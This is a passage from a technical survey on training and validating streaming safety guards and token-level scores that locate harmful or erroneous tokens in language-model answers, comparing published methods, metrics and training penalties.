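It takes less work to train the guard to find the location from many labelled answers. The simplest way is multiple-instance learning, which trains a model on groups of items with one label per group. A group is positive if at least one item in it is positive, and negative otherwise. Here each group is an answer, and the items are its tokens, each in its context.

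One way to train such a guard is to use the highest token score as the score of the whole answer. Training raises that score for unsafe answers and lowers it for safe ones. Commas and articles appear in safe answers as often as in unsafe ones, so their scores should stay low. If "Yes" and "safe" always occur together in bad answers, the guard can't separate them, and training would reinforce only whichever scored higher at the start.

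Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, a guard from 2026, spreads the training over all the tokens but concentrates it on the suspicious ones. The SingProbe report describes its loss as a softmax-weighted average. In simplified form:

weight of a token = exp(z of the token) ÷ Σ exp(z) over all tokens in the answer

loss = Σ weight × prediction error of the token

A higher raw score z means the guard rates a token as more harmful. The prediction error is the gap between the guard's prediction and the label of the whole answer. If z is 2 for "safe", 0 for "Yes" and −1 for the other six tokens, "safe" gets 70% of the weight, "Yes" gets 9% and the others get about 3% each. Training on the bad answer therefore mostly raises the score of "safe". In a safe answer, most of the weight goes to the token closest to causing a false alarm, and training lowers its score.

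The SingProbe report points out that the scores mean little when training begins. If the comma happened to start at 2, it would get most of the weight, and training on the bad answer would raise its score further. SingProbe, a small network that reads the answering model's internal states as it writes, therefore changes the weights:

weight of a token = exp(a × p ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(a × p ÷ T)

a = spread of the predictions ÷ τ, limited to between 0 and 1

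Here p is the predicted probability that the token is unsafe, the spread is the standard deviation of p over the training batch, and T and τ are constants. When the predictions are similar, a is close to 0 and each token in the dose answer gets about an eighth of the weight. As the guard's predictions spread out, a rises and tokens with higher p get more weight.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, change the labels instead of the weights. Their guard also reads the internal states of the answering model. In the first round of training, every token of an unsafe answer has a target of 1. In later rounds, the program looks at where the guard's own risk score rose in the previous round:

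c = sum of the rises up to this token ÷ sum of all the rises in the answer

target = b + (1 − b) × c

Any decrease in the score counts as 0. Over five rounds, b takes the values 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0, so the guard's own estimate gradually replaces the answer's label.

Suppose that after the first round, the risk score for the dose answer is 0.4 from "Yes", 0.5 from "doubling" and 0.9 from "safe" onwards. Starting from 0, the rises are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. The second-round targets are 0.72 for "Yes" and the comma, 0.78 from "doubling" to "is", and 1 from "safe" to the end. Unlike the Qwen team's labels, these targets spread the onset over several tokens, including "Yes".

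Wei and colleagues tested these targets on SGB-S-Eval, a set of model-written answers. They counted an answer as flagged if the guard labelled it unsafe at any point. When every token of an unsafe answer had a target of 1 in all five rounds, the guard raised 137 false alarms and missed 10 unsafe answers. With the refined targets, it raised 38 false alarms and missed 31 unsafe answers. F1, which balances false alarms against missed answers, rose from 87.68 to 93.57 out of 100.

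The false alarms probably fell because the guard was no longer trained to treat the harmless opening of an unsafe answer as unsafe. But this test doesn't measure how well the guard locates the harm, since flagging the wrong token of an unsafe answer still counts as a success. The refined targets also contain no outside evidence about where the harm begins. If the guard's score wrongly jumped at the comma in one round, the next round would train it to repeat the jump.

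Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, avoid training a token classifier altogether. They start from a guard that judges complete answers, on the theory that it must register danger internally as it reads. To extract these signals, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any one token. For each feature, the program takes its highest activation anywhere in an answer and compares safe answers with unsafe ones:

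feature score = (mean in unsafe answers − mean in safe answers) ÷ (standard deviation in unsafe answers + standard deviation in safe answers)

The method typically keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. To calculate a token's risk, it multiplies each feature's activation at that token by the feature's score and adds the results. For example, a feature with a mean of 2.0 in unsafe answers, a mean of 0.5 in safe ones and a standard deviation of 0.5 in both has a score of 1.5. If its activation is 2 at the word "safe" and 0 at the comma, it adds 3 to the risk of "safe" and nothing to the risk of the comma.

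NExT-Guard chooses its features by how well they separate whole safe answers from whole unsafe ones, so it can also pick up words that merely tend to accompany harm. If unsafe medical answers were often more cheerful than safe ones, it could choose a feature for cheerful language.

### Labelling words by part of speech

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 prompts and answers with a label for every word, and used it to train a guard called the Streaming Content Monitor.

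They first tried two other ways of labelling words. In one, they fed each harmful answer to two versions of the same model, one trained for safety and one with its safeguards removed, and marked a token as harmful if its probabilities in the two differed by more than 0.5. This resembles how some DPO methods weight tokens by contrasting a good model with a bad one. In the other, they asked GPT-4o-mini to make the answer harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and marked the deleted words as harmful.

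After reading through the results, Li and colleagues rejected both. They also trained a version of their monitor on each kind of label and tested whether it could tell harmful answers from benign ones:

| How the words got their labels | Benign answers recognised | Harmful answers recognised | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between two models | 82.57% | 99.22% | 89.92 |
| Deletion by GPT-4o-mini | 94.40% | 90.96% | 92.76 |
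| Part of speech | 97.91% | 97.97% | 97.91 |

These figures only measure verdicts on whole answers, so they don't show which method finds the right words. The comparison between models might mark "Yes" in the dose answer, which would look wrong to a reader searching for harmful content but would be right by action value. The deletion method's instructions may have hurt its results. One example given to GPT-4o-mini was a harmless sentence about treating people kindly regardless of their beliefs, and the sample answer deleted "regardless of".

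Li and colleagues adopted a three-step method. A language model splits each answer into sentences and labels each one as harmful or harmless. The program then discards answers whose sentence labels contradict the answer's label, such as a harmful answer with no harmful sentence. Finally, it marks every noun, verb and adjective in the remaining harmful sentences as harmful and everything else as benign.

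In harmful answers to harmful prompts, 46.0% of the sentences and 32.8% of the words were labelled harmful. If the harmful sentences were of average length, the rule marked about 71% of their words. It therefore narrows the location to a sentence but does little to show which words in that sentence are harmful. In the dose answer, it would mark "doubling", "dose", "safe" and possibly "is", depending on how the software classifies that word. It would never mark "Yes", and it would mark "dose" as strongly as "safe".

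The SingProbe team inspected the FineHarm labels and found substantial noise. They also object that harm often lies in a combination of words, so labelling single words is unreliable under any labelling rule. That criticism applies less to a guard that reads each token along with the text before it, since its score for the word "safe" can reflect an earlier "doubling the dose".

The Streaming Content Monitor learns from both levels of label. One part of the network scores each token, while another reads the whole answer and predicts its label. A consistency loss connects the two:

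consistency loss = −log(1 − c + c × m)

Here c is the predicted probability that the whole answer is harmful and m is the highest token score. If c is 0.9 and m is 0.2, the loss is 1.27. Raising m to 0.95 reduces the loss to 0.05. The loss thus penalises a high probability of harm for the whole answer when no token has a high score.

Li and colleagues also want every token of a benign answer to count as benign, but this formula hardly enforces that. With c at 0.05 and m at 0.9, the loss is only 0.005, so the enforcement has to come from the word labels.

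In use, the monitor drops the part that reads the whole answer and stops the text after a set number of harmful tokens (four in the main tests). Removing the consistency loss from training lowered average F1 for all three monitor sizes, from 97.91 to 92.53 for the middle size and by about one point for the others.

The monitor reacts to some words that are never labelled harmful in its training data. In one answer, it responded to "However" between a warning that poaching is illegal and instructions for doing it. The part-of-speech rule never labels conjunctions as harmful, so the monitor must have learned that this one often comes before harm. Its output is therefore closer to action value than its labels were, though a penalty on "However" would be useful only if it applied in that context.

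### Judging the answer and finding the place

Streaming guards judge whole answers nearly as well as guards that wait for the end. On seven English test sets, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged an F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads complete answers. The monitor from Li and colleagues reached 95.64 to 97.91 on FineHarm, although it read only 18% of a harmful answer on average before stopping it. That score is high partly because the monitor was tested on the same kind of data it was trained on. When Fang and colleagues tested the largest monitor on three other sets of answers, its average F1 was 74.5.

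In the same test, NExT-Guard averaged 84.3 across three datasets, and the best of the other streaming guards averaged 77.0. The lead came entirely from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the other guard scored 63.7. NExT-Guard was 3.4 points behind on one of the remaining datasets and 0.2 points ahead on the other, so without SafeRLHF its average would have been 1.6 points lower than the other guard's.

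None of these figures measures whether a guard stopped in the right place. Stopping after 18% of an answer is not necessarily premature, because the harmful answers in FineHarm have about 21 sentences each and nearly half of those are harmful. If the harmful sentences were scattered at random, the first would fall within the opening three about 84% of the time. Li and colleagues measured only the verdict on the whole answer, so an early stop could be correct or just lucky.

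The Qwen team did test whether the guard flags the right part of an answer. Because annotators rarely agree on exact tokens, the team asked them to mark the first sentence in which an answer became unsafe or controversial, and dropped the answers on which they disagreed. In the remaining 813, the guard's first flag fell in the marked sentence nearly 86% of the time. This is good evidence for long answers, but the dose answer is a single sentence, so even a flag on the comma would have counted as a hit.

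Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are harder to monitor. In another 569 samples that included this working, the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 66.8% of the time. Since 128 tokens may contain several sentences, detection within that range is a weak guide to which tokens to penalise.

The 813 answers are all unsafe, so they also give no indication of how many false alarms the guard raises. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, repeated the test with the smallest version of the guard and set the threshold so that it flagged no more than 5% of a separate set of safe answers. They did the same for SingProbe and for ToRA, a guard of their own that shares most of its computation with the answering model:

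| Guard | Unsafe answers detected | First flag inside the unsafe passage | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 77.1% | 7 tokens |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 75.6% | 5 tokens |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 61.5% | 7 tokens |

When Qwen3Guard-Stream detected an unsafe answer, its first flag was in the right passage about 91% of the time, compared with about 90% for ToRA and 86% for SingProbe. Most failures were therefore answers the guards missed altogether. A stricter limit of 1% false alarms reduced detection to 61.0% for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 48.5% for SingProbe.

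Zibakhsh and colleagues trained ToRA on the Qwen team's labels, so its good result is not independent support for them. They used Qwen3Guard-Stream to mark where each unsafe training answer became unsafe, but it found such a point in only 88.4% of those answers. For the rest, they labelled the sampled tokens within the answer as safe and only the last one as unsafe. A guard trained this way can learn Qwen3Guard-Stream's mistakes about where answers become unsafe.

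The SingProbe team used a different measure of location, the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is guessing. They calculated it for whole answers and for single tokens, and averaged the results over three test sets. The first four guards below had the same training data, network design and underlying model, so they differ only in how they were taught:

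| Guard | AUC for answers | AUC for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same label and weight for every token | 0.974 | 0.923 |
| Softmax weights, as in Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| Kelp | 0.991 | 0.919 |
| SingProbe | 0.989 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4 billion parameters | 0.964 | 0.899 |

Of the four matched guards, Kelp, an Alibaba method based on the assumption that risk develops along a similar course in every harmful answer, performed best on whole answers and worst on tokens. A developer who chose a guard by its verdicts on whole answers would therefore pick the worst of the four for locating harm. Softmax weighting clearly improved the token-level results. SingProbe's adjustment for unreliable early scores made almost no further difference, slightly raising token AUC on one test set and slightly lowering it on the other two.

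The token AUC also makes location look easier than it is. Suppose a guard gives 0.9 to every token in unsafe answers and 0.1 to every token in safe ones, so its scores don't show where an unsafe answer becomes unsafe. If the harmless openings of unsafe answers contain a fifth of all safe tokens, and the AUC is calculated over the tokens of all answers together, this guard still gets 0.90. The difference between 0.923 and 0.948 is therefore more meaningful than either number alone.

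In existing datasets, harm usually begins near the start of an answer, so a guard can appear accurate by reacting to the question. The SingProbe team therefore built a harder test set, SingStreamBench, which includes unsafe questions with safe refusals, and unsafe answers that begin with harmless background or a disclaimer. On the 210 manually checked examples, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream had a token AUC of 0.868, compared with 0.955 on FineHarm. SingProbe scored 0.960 on the new set with its larger underlying model.

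SingProbe located harm better than Qwen3Guard-Stream in a test by its own team, but worse when Zibakhsh and colleagues used the Qwen team's data. The tests also used different model sizes and measures, so it is hard to say which guard is better at finding where an answer becomes unsafe.

Only Fang and colleagues compared guards with human marks on individual tokens. They chose 300 answers in which the unsafe words were easy to identify, and annotators marked the tokens with explicitly harmful content. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor both tended to flag an answer before the first marked token, often near the start. NExT-Guard's flags followed the human marks more closely. However, they compared overall distributions of positions, which can match even when a guard is early in some answers and late in others.

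Fang and colleagues interpret the early alarms as overreactions to single keywords. A flag at the start of the correct sentence would count as early in their test but as a hit in the Qwen team's, which may explain some of the difference between the two results. An early flag can also be correct when judged by action value. In the dose answer, a guard that flagged "Yes" would be five words ahead of the human mark.

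## Checking the chosen tokens before training on them

Harmful tokens are usually a small minority, so a detector can be right about most of an answer and still be wrong about half of the tokens it flags. Suppose an answer of 200 tokens contains 10 harmful ones. A detector with a recall of 90% flags 9 of them. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags an average of 9.5 of the 190 harmless tokens. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is then 9 ÷ 18.5, or 49%. With recall held at 90%, precision depends on the false-positive rate and on how rare the harmful tokens are:

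| Harmful tokens in 200 | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 9 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 1.9 | 83% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 48% |

A high AUC does not rule this out. The best streaming guards had a token AUC of about 0.95. If the scores of harmful and harmless tokens follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC must flag about 15% of harmless tokens to catch 90% of the harmful ones. In the answer with 10 harmful tokens, it would flag 9 of them along with 28 harmless tokens, a precision of 24%.

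A precision of 24% is still higher than that of uniform blame, which penalises all 200 tokens with a precision of 5%. But GRPO's undeserved penalties tend to cancel over many samples, while a detector's false alarms cancel only if they are random. If the detector flags "wait" in every bad answer and nothing rewards "wait" in good ones, the model gradually stops writing the word.

How much harm a missed token does depends on how training treats unflagged tokens. CUT reinforces them. *Pivot-SD* (2026), a method for models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right, penalises only selected tokens, because failed answers often contain valid syntax or correct algebra. With this approach, a missed token is neither reinforced nor penalised, and the detector may catch the same error in another answer. Random misses therefore only slow learning, but if the detector always misses an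 opening "Yes", training will not correct it however many answers it uses.

### Three questions about a token score

Nguyen and colleagues, at Salesforce, tested contrast scores by asking whether the score tracks success, whether the judge wrote the feedback after reading the answer being scored, and how the training loss uses the score.

Their main experiments used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which they trained on mathematics problems and tested on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They scored tokens with the two-sided contrast described earlier, using helpful and misleading explanations generated by a judge model. The judge was given the problem, the reference solution, gpt-oss-20b's answer and whether that answer was correct.

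Nguyen and colleagues averaged the token scores over each answer and checked whether correct answers scored higher than incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.505 (95% interval 0.483 to 0.524), no better than guessing, and it fell to 0.474 after they corrected for answer length. A judge model with the same material picked the better of two solutions in 51 of 54 cases, so the information needed to do better was available.

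Nguyen and colleagues also measured the one-sided score, using only the helpful explanation. It averaged −0.033 per token in correct answers and −0.050 in incorrect ones. When the added text is the same for every candidate token, the average of this score over the model's own choices can never be above 0, whatever that text is. The negative score for correct answers therefore means little, though Nguyen and colleagues count it against the method. The small gap between correct and incorrect answers is more informative.

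The second question matters because feedback about an answer tends to repeat its words. If a judge writes "The answer says that doubling the dose is safe", the word "safe" may become more likely just because the feedback contains it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore scored each answer with feedback on a different answer to the same problem. With feedback on the answer itself, the AUC in this comparison was 0.588. With feedback on other answers, it was 0.512 for one kind of feedback and 0.416 for another. The 0.416 figure rose to 0.587 when they compared only answers to the same problem. Using feedback on other answers therefore did not produce a reliable score.

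Even in theory, using feedback from a separate answer would not guarantee a correct score. Suppose nine in ten of the model's answers call a double dose safe, and feedback on one answer raises another answer's score when the two agree. The score will then favour "safe", whether or not it is.

For the third question, they trained the model with GRPO alone and with five ways of adding the token score to GRPO's advantage. Accuracy is the average over four answers to each AIME problem:

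| Training | Accuracy | Difference from GRPO, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 64.2% | |
| Token score, reduced where the model is nearly certain | 33.9% | −30.4 |
| Token score, with extreme contrasts limited | 27.5% | −36.7 |
| Token score, with both changes | 30.0% | −34.2 |
| Token score and a full penalty for moving away from a reference model | 24.2% | −40.0 |
| Token score and the part of that penalty aligned with it | 25.0% | −39.2 |

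Nguyen and colleagues ran each version only once, but every 95% interval for the difference lies well below 0. Unfinished answers don't explain the gap, because GRPO's model reached the length limit in 23.3% of its answers and the others in at most 4.2%. The token scores may have led the model to reason more briefly.

In the first three variants, a token score could not reverse the sign of the answer's advantage. GEAR has the same safeguard and did better than GRPO, but its weights stay within 10% of uniform. In these three variants, a token score could add or subtract up to 0.5, and the final advantage was limited to between −1 and 1. Keeping the sign of the answer's advantage is evidently not enough if the token scores are large and unreliable.

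The loss also determines which tokens have the most influence. In a separate run without the rule that turns off the token score when GRPO's advantage is 0, the most uncertain tenth of tokens received 57% to 71% of the total absolute token advantage. This may be reasonable, because real choices such as "Yes" or "No" also fall at uncertain positions. But when the score cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, most of this weight is probably noise.

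Before training, Nguyen and colleagues also centred the scores by subtracting the average over all candidates at the same position. In the earlier SDPO example, the criticism lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.60 to 0.05 and raised that of "No" from 0.30 to 0.90. If the remaining probability belongs to "Maybe", which falls from 0.10 to 0.05, its raw score is −0.69. The average score is −1.23, so the centred score for "Maybe" is +0.54. The sign changes because the criticism counts less against "Maybe" than against the model's average choice. Before any clipping, subtracting the same number from every candidate's score leaves the expected update unchanged.

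The results were much better in biology. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO and gave the teacher only the correct answer to each question. With the model's reasoning mode off, the AUC was 0.924 and accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose from 31.50% to 58.25%. With it on, the AUC was 0.813 and accuracy rose from 26.25% to 54.25%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the AUC is a practical test to run before training. This is plausible, but the biology and mathematics experiments also differed in model, feedback and training method, so they provide little evidence that the AUC itself predicts the result of training.

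### What failure on whole answers proves

Nguyen and colleagues make a stronger claim about the mathematics result. They argue that if token scores cannot separate correct answers from incorrect ones, they must also be wrong about individual tokens, because correct token scores would add up to a correct ranking of answers.

Their own first proposition leaves room for exceptions. It says that a token score favours the same small changes to the model as the action value Q, up to a common scale, exactly when at each position

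score = offset + scale × Q

The scale must be positive, but the scale and offset can both differ between positions. Large offsets in some contexts could therefore give a bad answer a higher total than a good one, even if the score ranked the candidates correctly at every position. Nguyen and colleagues removed the offsets by centring the scores before they calculated the AUC of 0.505, but centring doesn't remove the differences in scale.

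Suppose half of a model's answers to the dose question open with "Yes", which has a Q of 0.10, and half open with "No", which has a Q of 0.90. The expected score before the first token is 0.50. Let the scale be 3 for the first token and 1 for the rest, and consider two unusual answers:

| Answer | Verdict | First token | Remaining tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, but only if your doctor agrees. | Good | 3 × (−0.40) = −1.20 | +0.90 | −0.30 |
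| No problem, doubling the dose is safe. | Bad | 3 × 0.40 = +1.20 | −0.90 | +0.30 |

The bad answer gets the higher total even though every token score has the right sign. But these reversals are rare here, because only one answer in ten turns out differently from its opening. The AUC over all the model's answers would still be 0.99.

If centred scores rank the candidate tokens correctly at every position, and the feedback was fixed before the model wrote the answer, then good answers must have a higher average total score than bad answers to the same question, unless the choice of token never matters. This is because the score and Q rise together at each position, and centring makes the effects of different positions on each other cancel on average.

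The claim is nearly right, but it applies to a different measurement. Nguyen and colleagues limited the size of the scores, divided the totals by the length of the answer and compared answers to different problems. The judge had also read the answers before writing the feedback. Any of these steps could hide a valid signal, and the change from 0.416 to 0.587 shows how much the choice of answers to compare can matter. An AUC also ignores the size of the differences between scores, so a few very large scores can raise the average for good answers without changing the AUC much.

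An AUC of 0.505 is therefore strong evidence against this score, but it doesn't prove that the score is wrong about every token. A better test would take answers to the same question and compare their average centred totals before clipping, using feedback from a judge that had not read the answers.

A score can pass such a test without finding the faulty tokens. For example, a score that assigned the whole verdict to the full stop would separate the answers perfectly. In the biology experiment, the teacher's prompt contained the correct answer, so the high AUC may come mainly from the tokens that state the model's final choice.

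### Reading the flagged words

A developer can learn more by checking the flags directly. The easiest check to start with is reading the most frequently flagged tokens in context. Commas, articles and connecting words are common in any text, so the developer should compare their share of the flags with their share of all tokens. If the shares are equal, the detector may be flagging tokens at random.

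Often only a few tokens per answer need reading. In the answers that *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) examined, 3.08% of tokens accounted for 51.78% of the total absolute score. In a 200-token answer, that would be about six tokens. The highest-scoring tokens may still be the wrong ones, though. According to Nguyen and colleagues, *Privileged, but Biased* (Harne and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the teacher's influence fell on punctuation and common function words.

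Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found a more serious pattern. They gave a teacher model information about the solution to a mathematics problem and had it score answers from a student model without that information. The teacher gave low scores to words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe", which often introduce a second thought. The student may need to reconsider its reasoning, even though a teacher that has the solution has little reason to. In one correct answer, "but" scored −12.70, meaning that the teacher gave it a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did.

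Training had the effect one would expect from such scores. For Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy on three sets of competition problems was:

| Teacher | Accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2% | 3.85 |
| Larger model without the solution | 39.2% | 3.79 |
| Larger model with the solution | 35.0% | 2.54 |
| Same model with the solution | 30.8% | Not reported |

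All five reasoning models that Kaur and colleagues trained on their own scores in this way became less accurate, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. The drop appeared mainly when the models could write more than 30,000 tokens. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000, they did about as well as before or better, so a developer who tested only short answers would have missed the problem. Kaur and colleagues do not claim that losing words like "wait" caused the drop.

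The tokens with the highest positive scores are also worth checking. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* reports that some trained models wrote phrases such as "the given solution" when they had not been given one. They presumably learned the phrase from a teacher whose prompt contained a solution.

Reading the flags can reveal a suspicious pattern, but it can't prove that a particular flag is wrong. The dose answer would be correct if it said "not safe", so its only error could be a missing function word. A flag on "However" can also be justified if the model usually writes something dangerous after that word.

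### Swapping the feedback

A detector that uses written feedback should give different results when the feedback changes. The simplest test is to replace the criticism with one about an unrelated question and score the answer again. If "doubling" is still flagged when the criticism is about the structure of an essay, the detector is reacting to the presence of criticism rather than its content. Shen and colleagues do the reverse in their correction for generic words, keeping the feedback and changing the question.

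Replacing the feedback with feedback on another answer to the same question tests whether the score merely reflects a description of the original answer, but the result is harder to interpret. If both answers call a double dose safe, the same criticism applies to both, so a flag that remains after the swap may well be correct. A correct flag may also disappear if the other answer had a different fault.

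Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, extended the swap to training. They trained models to match a teacher whose prompt normally contains the solution to the problem, then replaced this solution with other text. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on the 2024 AIME was:

| Text in the teacher's prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 23.2% |
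| Solution to the same problem | 30.8% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 31.5% |
| The same algebra problem and solution every time | 35.8% |
| That algebra solution with an error added | 36.0% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% |
| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 5.2% |

A flawed solution to an unrelated algebra problem helped more than the correct solution to the student's own problem, even though it contains no information about where the student went wrong. With Qwen3-8B, using solutions to other problems gave scores 9 to 11 points higher than using the solution to the same problem on three sets of competition problems. Ichihara and colleagues ran each version only once, so the ranking may be partly chance, but the results show that an improvement after training is not evidence that the token scores found the errors. The teacher may just have passed on a better way of writing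 solutions.

The swap can therefore reveal when a score does not depend on the right feedback. A score that does depend on it may still pick out the wrong words, as the earlier example of a comment about a pharmacist shows.

### Comparing the flags with marked errors

A developer needs a set of answers with marked errors to check token scores. Single illustrations often look convincing, but they give no false-positive rate. Gensyn's *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* includes one with the largest changes around a bug in a program, although the post notes that correct tokens can also lose probability.

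In October 2026, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, ran this test on logic puzzles and mathematics problems. For the main results, a language model marked the sentences that contained errors, and the researchers kept only the marks that two judge models both accepted. For two of the three student models, one of the judges was the same model that had made the marks. They then measured how far the teacher's probabilities changed just after the first error and compared this with error-free passages earlier in the same answer:

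Z = (change at the error − mean change in error-free passages) ÷ standard deviation in error-free passages

A Z near 0 means that the score does not stand out at the error. They also subtracted the effect of a solution or criticism from another problem, which builds the swap test into the measurement. A separate Z measured whether the student's own tokens became less likely at the error, where a negative value is correct. The ranges cover three models and three sets of problems:

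| Text in the teacher's prompt | Z for location | Z for the student's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | −0.17 to 0.21 | −0.41 to 0.17 |
| Criticism by the model itself | 0.13 to 0.54 | −0.42 to −0.01 |
| Criticism by GPT-5.2 | 0.63 to 1.20 | −0.90 to −0.29 |

Given only the correct solution, the teacher barely located the errors. Comparing two long texts to find a mistake takes reasoning, and a model that only scores existing tokens never writes that reasoning out. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote a criticism using the same solution, it quoted a sentence within five sentences of a marked error in 18% to 21% of answers. GPT-5.2 did so in 57% to 67%. Some of these matches may be luck, because the critics had instructions to favour finding errors over avoiding false alarms.

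The criticisms also had the opposite effect to the solutions in Kaur and colleagues' experiments. On the logic puzzles, words such as "Wait" and "Actually" became the teacher's top choice at 23.9% of the positions after an error, compared with 7.7% elsewhere.

Nguyen and colleagues' judge also wrote explanations, but their score still failed. One difference is that Maniparambil and colleagues' critics quoted each faulty sentence word for word. When Maniparambil and colleagues tested the quotation and the explanation separately, the quotation mainly helped to locate the error, while the explanation mainly made the wrong tokens less likely. The token scores may therefore largely reflect a location that the critic has already found. A developer with a good critic should test whether penalising the quoted sentence works just as well.

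Even the better scores make many mistakes. If the score varies as much at errors as elsewhere, a Z of 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76. If single tokens behaved the same way, a score that caught 5 of the 10 harmful tokens in a 200-token answer would also flag about 30 harmless ones, a precision of 14%. This estimate is rough because Maniparambil and colleagues measured short passages, but it suggests that such scores are better suited to adjusting a penalty than to choosing which tokens receive one.

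Marked errors can also help a developer choose feedback before training. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of added information on tasks that require a series of actions. Choosing the kind whose effect was most concentrated at error steps gave better results than choosing at random. Choosing by the overall difference between teacher and student could favour misleading information. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, found that the initial difference did not predict which information would train the best model.

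Human marks avoid errors that the marking models share with the detector, but annotators often disagree. The translation annotators discussed earlier agreed with one another at an F1 of at most 0.51, so we shouldn't expect a detector to match one person's marks much more closely than another person does. Human marks also show where the bad content is, but not which token led to it.

### Replacing a flagged token

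The most direct way to check a flagged token's action value is to replace the token and compare the verdicts. A program cuts the answer just before the flagged token, then has the model finish it several times with that token and several times with a different one. The program should draw the replacements from the model's own probabilities, excluding only the flagged token.

The numbers given earlier for the dose answer show how much work this takes. Samples needed are for each version, to have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

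| Token | Success rate with the token | Success rate with alternatives | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10% | 95% | About 5 |
| safe | 2% | 22% | About 40 |
| doubling | 8% | 12% | About 900 |

A few samples are enough to confirm a decisive token, but a weak effect may need too many to be worth checking. Testing every flag is unnecessary. If precision is near 50%, testing 100 randomly chosen flags estimates it to within about 10 percentage points, provided each test is reliable.

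Recall is much harder to estimate. In the 200-token answer, the detector with a 5% false-positive rate leaves about 180 tokens unflagged, and only one of them is harmful. A random sample of 100 unflagged tokens from such answers would contain no harmful token 58% of the time. A more efficient method is to take errors that people have marked, test whether those tokens affect the verdict, and count how many of them the detector flagged.

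Replacing a token can also miss a harmful claim. If the model replaces "safe" with "fine", the answer is still dangerous and the test shows no difference. This correctly indicates that avoiding the word "safe" would achieve little, but the claim is still harmful, so replacing the whole claim is a better test. The check also inherits any mistakes in the verdict, and its results apply only to the current model. Once training has taught the model to recover from "Yes", flagging that token may no longer be correct.

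## Penalising the chosen tokens without breaking the model

The wrong kind of penalty can ruin a model even when a detector finds the right tokens. Xu and colleagues trained one version of CUT without its detector, applying the unlikelihood penalty to every token of the bad answers. Training failed to converge, and they report scores of 0 on both TruthfulQA and a summarisation test. On the summarisation test, full CUT scored 40.12 and the starting model 23.44. The zeros probably indicate a failed run rather than measured accuracy, since a model ranking TruthfulQA's answer options at random would still get some right.

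Xu and colleagues do not explain the failure. One possible cause is that removing the detector also removed the part of L₁ that raises the probability of unflagged tokens, because every token then counted as flagged. The training data for the TruthfulQA run also contained no good answers, so nothing raised the probability of any answer in a prompt without a judgment. However, the summarisation data did contain good answers, and that run failed too.

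### How hard a penalty pushes on each token

The formula for unlikelihood suggests another cause, although this is a derivation and not something Xu and colleagues tested. A model computes its probabilities from the tokens' logits:

p(token) = exp(its logit) ÷ Σ exp(logit of each token in the vocabulary)

The push on a token is the rate at which the loss changes with that token's own logit. There are two common ways to lower a probability:

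unlikelihood: loss = −log(1 − p), push = p

log-probability penalty: loss = log p, push = 1 − p

GRPO and DPO push down the log-probability, with extra factors in front. For the dose answer, the invented probabilities from the beginning give:

| Token | Probability | Push from unlikelihood | Push from the log-probability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| , | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
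| doubling | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| the | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| dose | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| safe | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Unlikelihood pushes hardest on "the". "Yes" and "safe" together receive 21% of its total push, compared with 40% under the log-probability penalty. The difference is larger for a model that makes the mistake less often. If "safe" had a probability of 0.30 and the comma 0.95, unlikelihood would push on "safe" with a strength of 0.30 and on the comma with 0.95, while the log-probability penalty would push on "safe" with 0.70 and on the comma with 0.05.

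Nearly every bad answer contains commas and articles, so a uniform unlikelihood penalty repeatedly penalises these same tokens across examples. CUT's dynamic weight would make this worse if it stayed on during the run, because it penalises tokens more heavily when they are likely given the criticism, and grammatical words are likely given almost any prompt.

The failure could also have been numerical. The unlikelihood loss grows without limit as p approaches 1, and a common 16-bit number format rounds 0.999 to 1. Calculating in higher precision can avoid this. CUT's detector gives some protection against both problems, because it cannot flag tokens that are nearly certain under praise.

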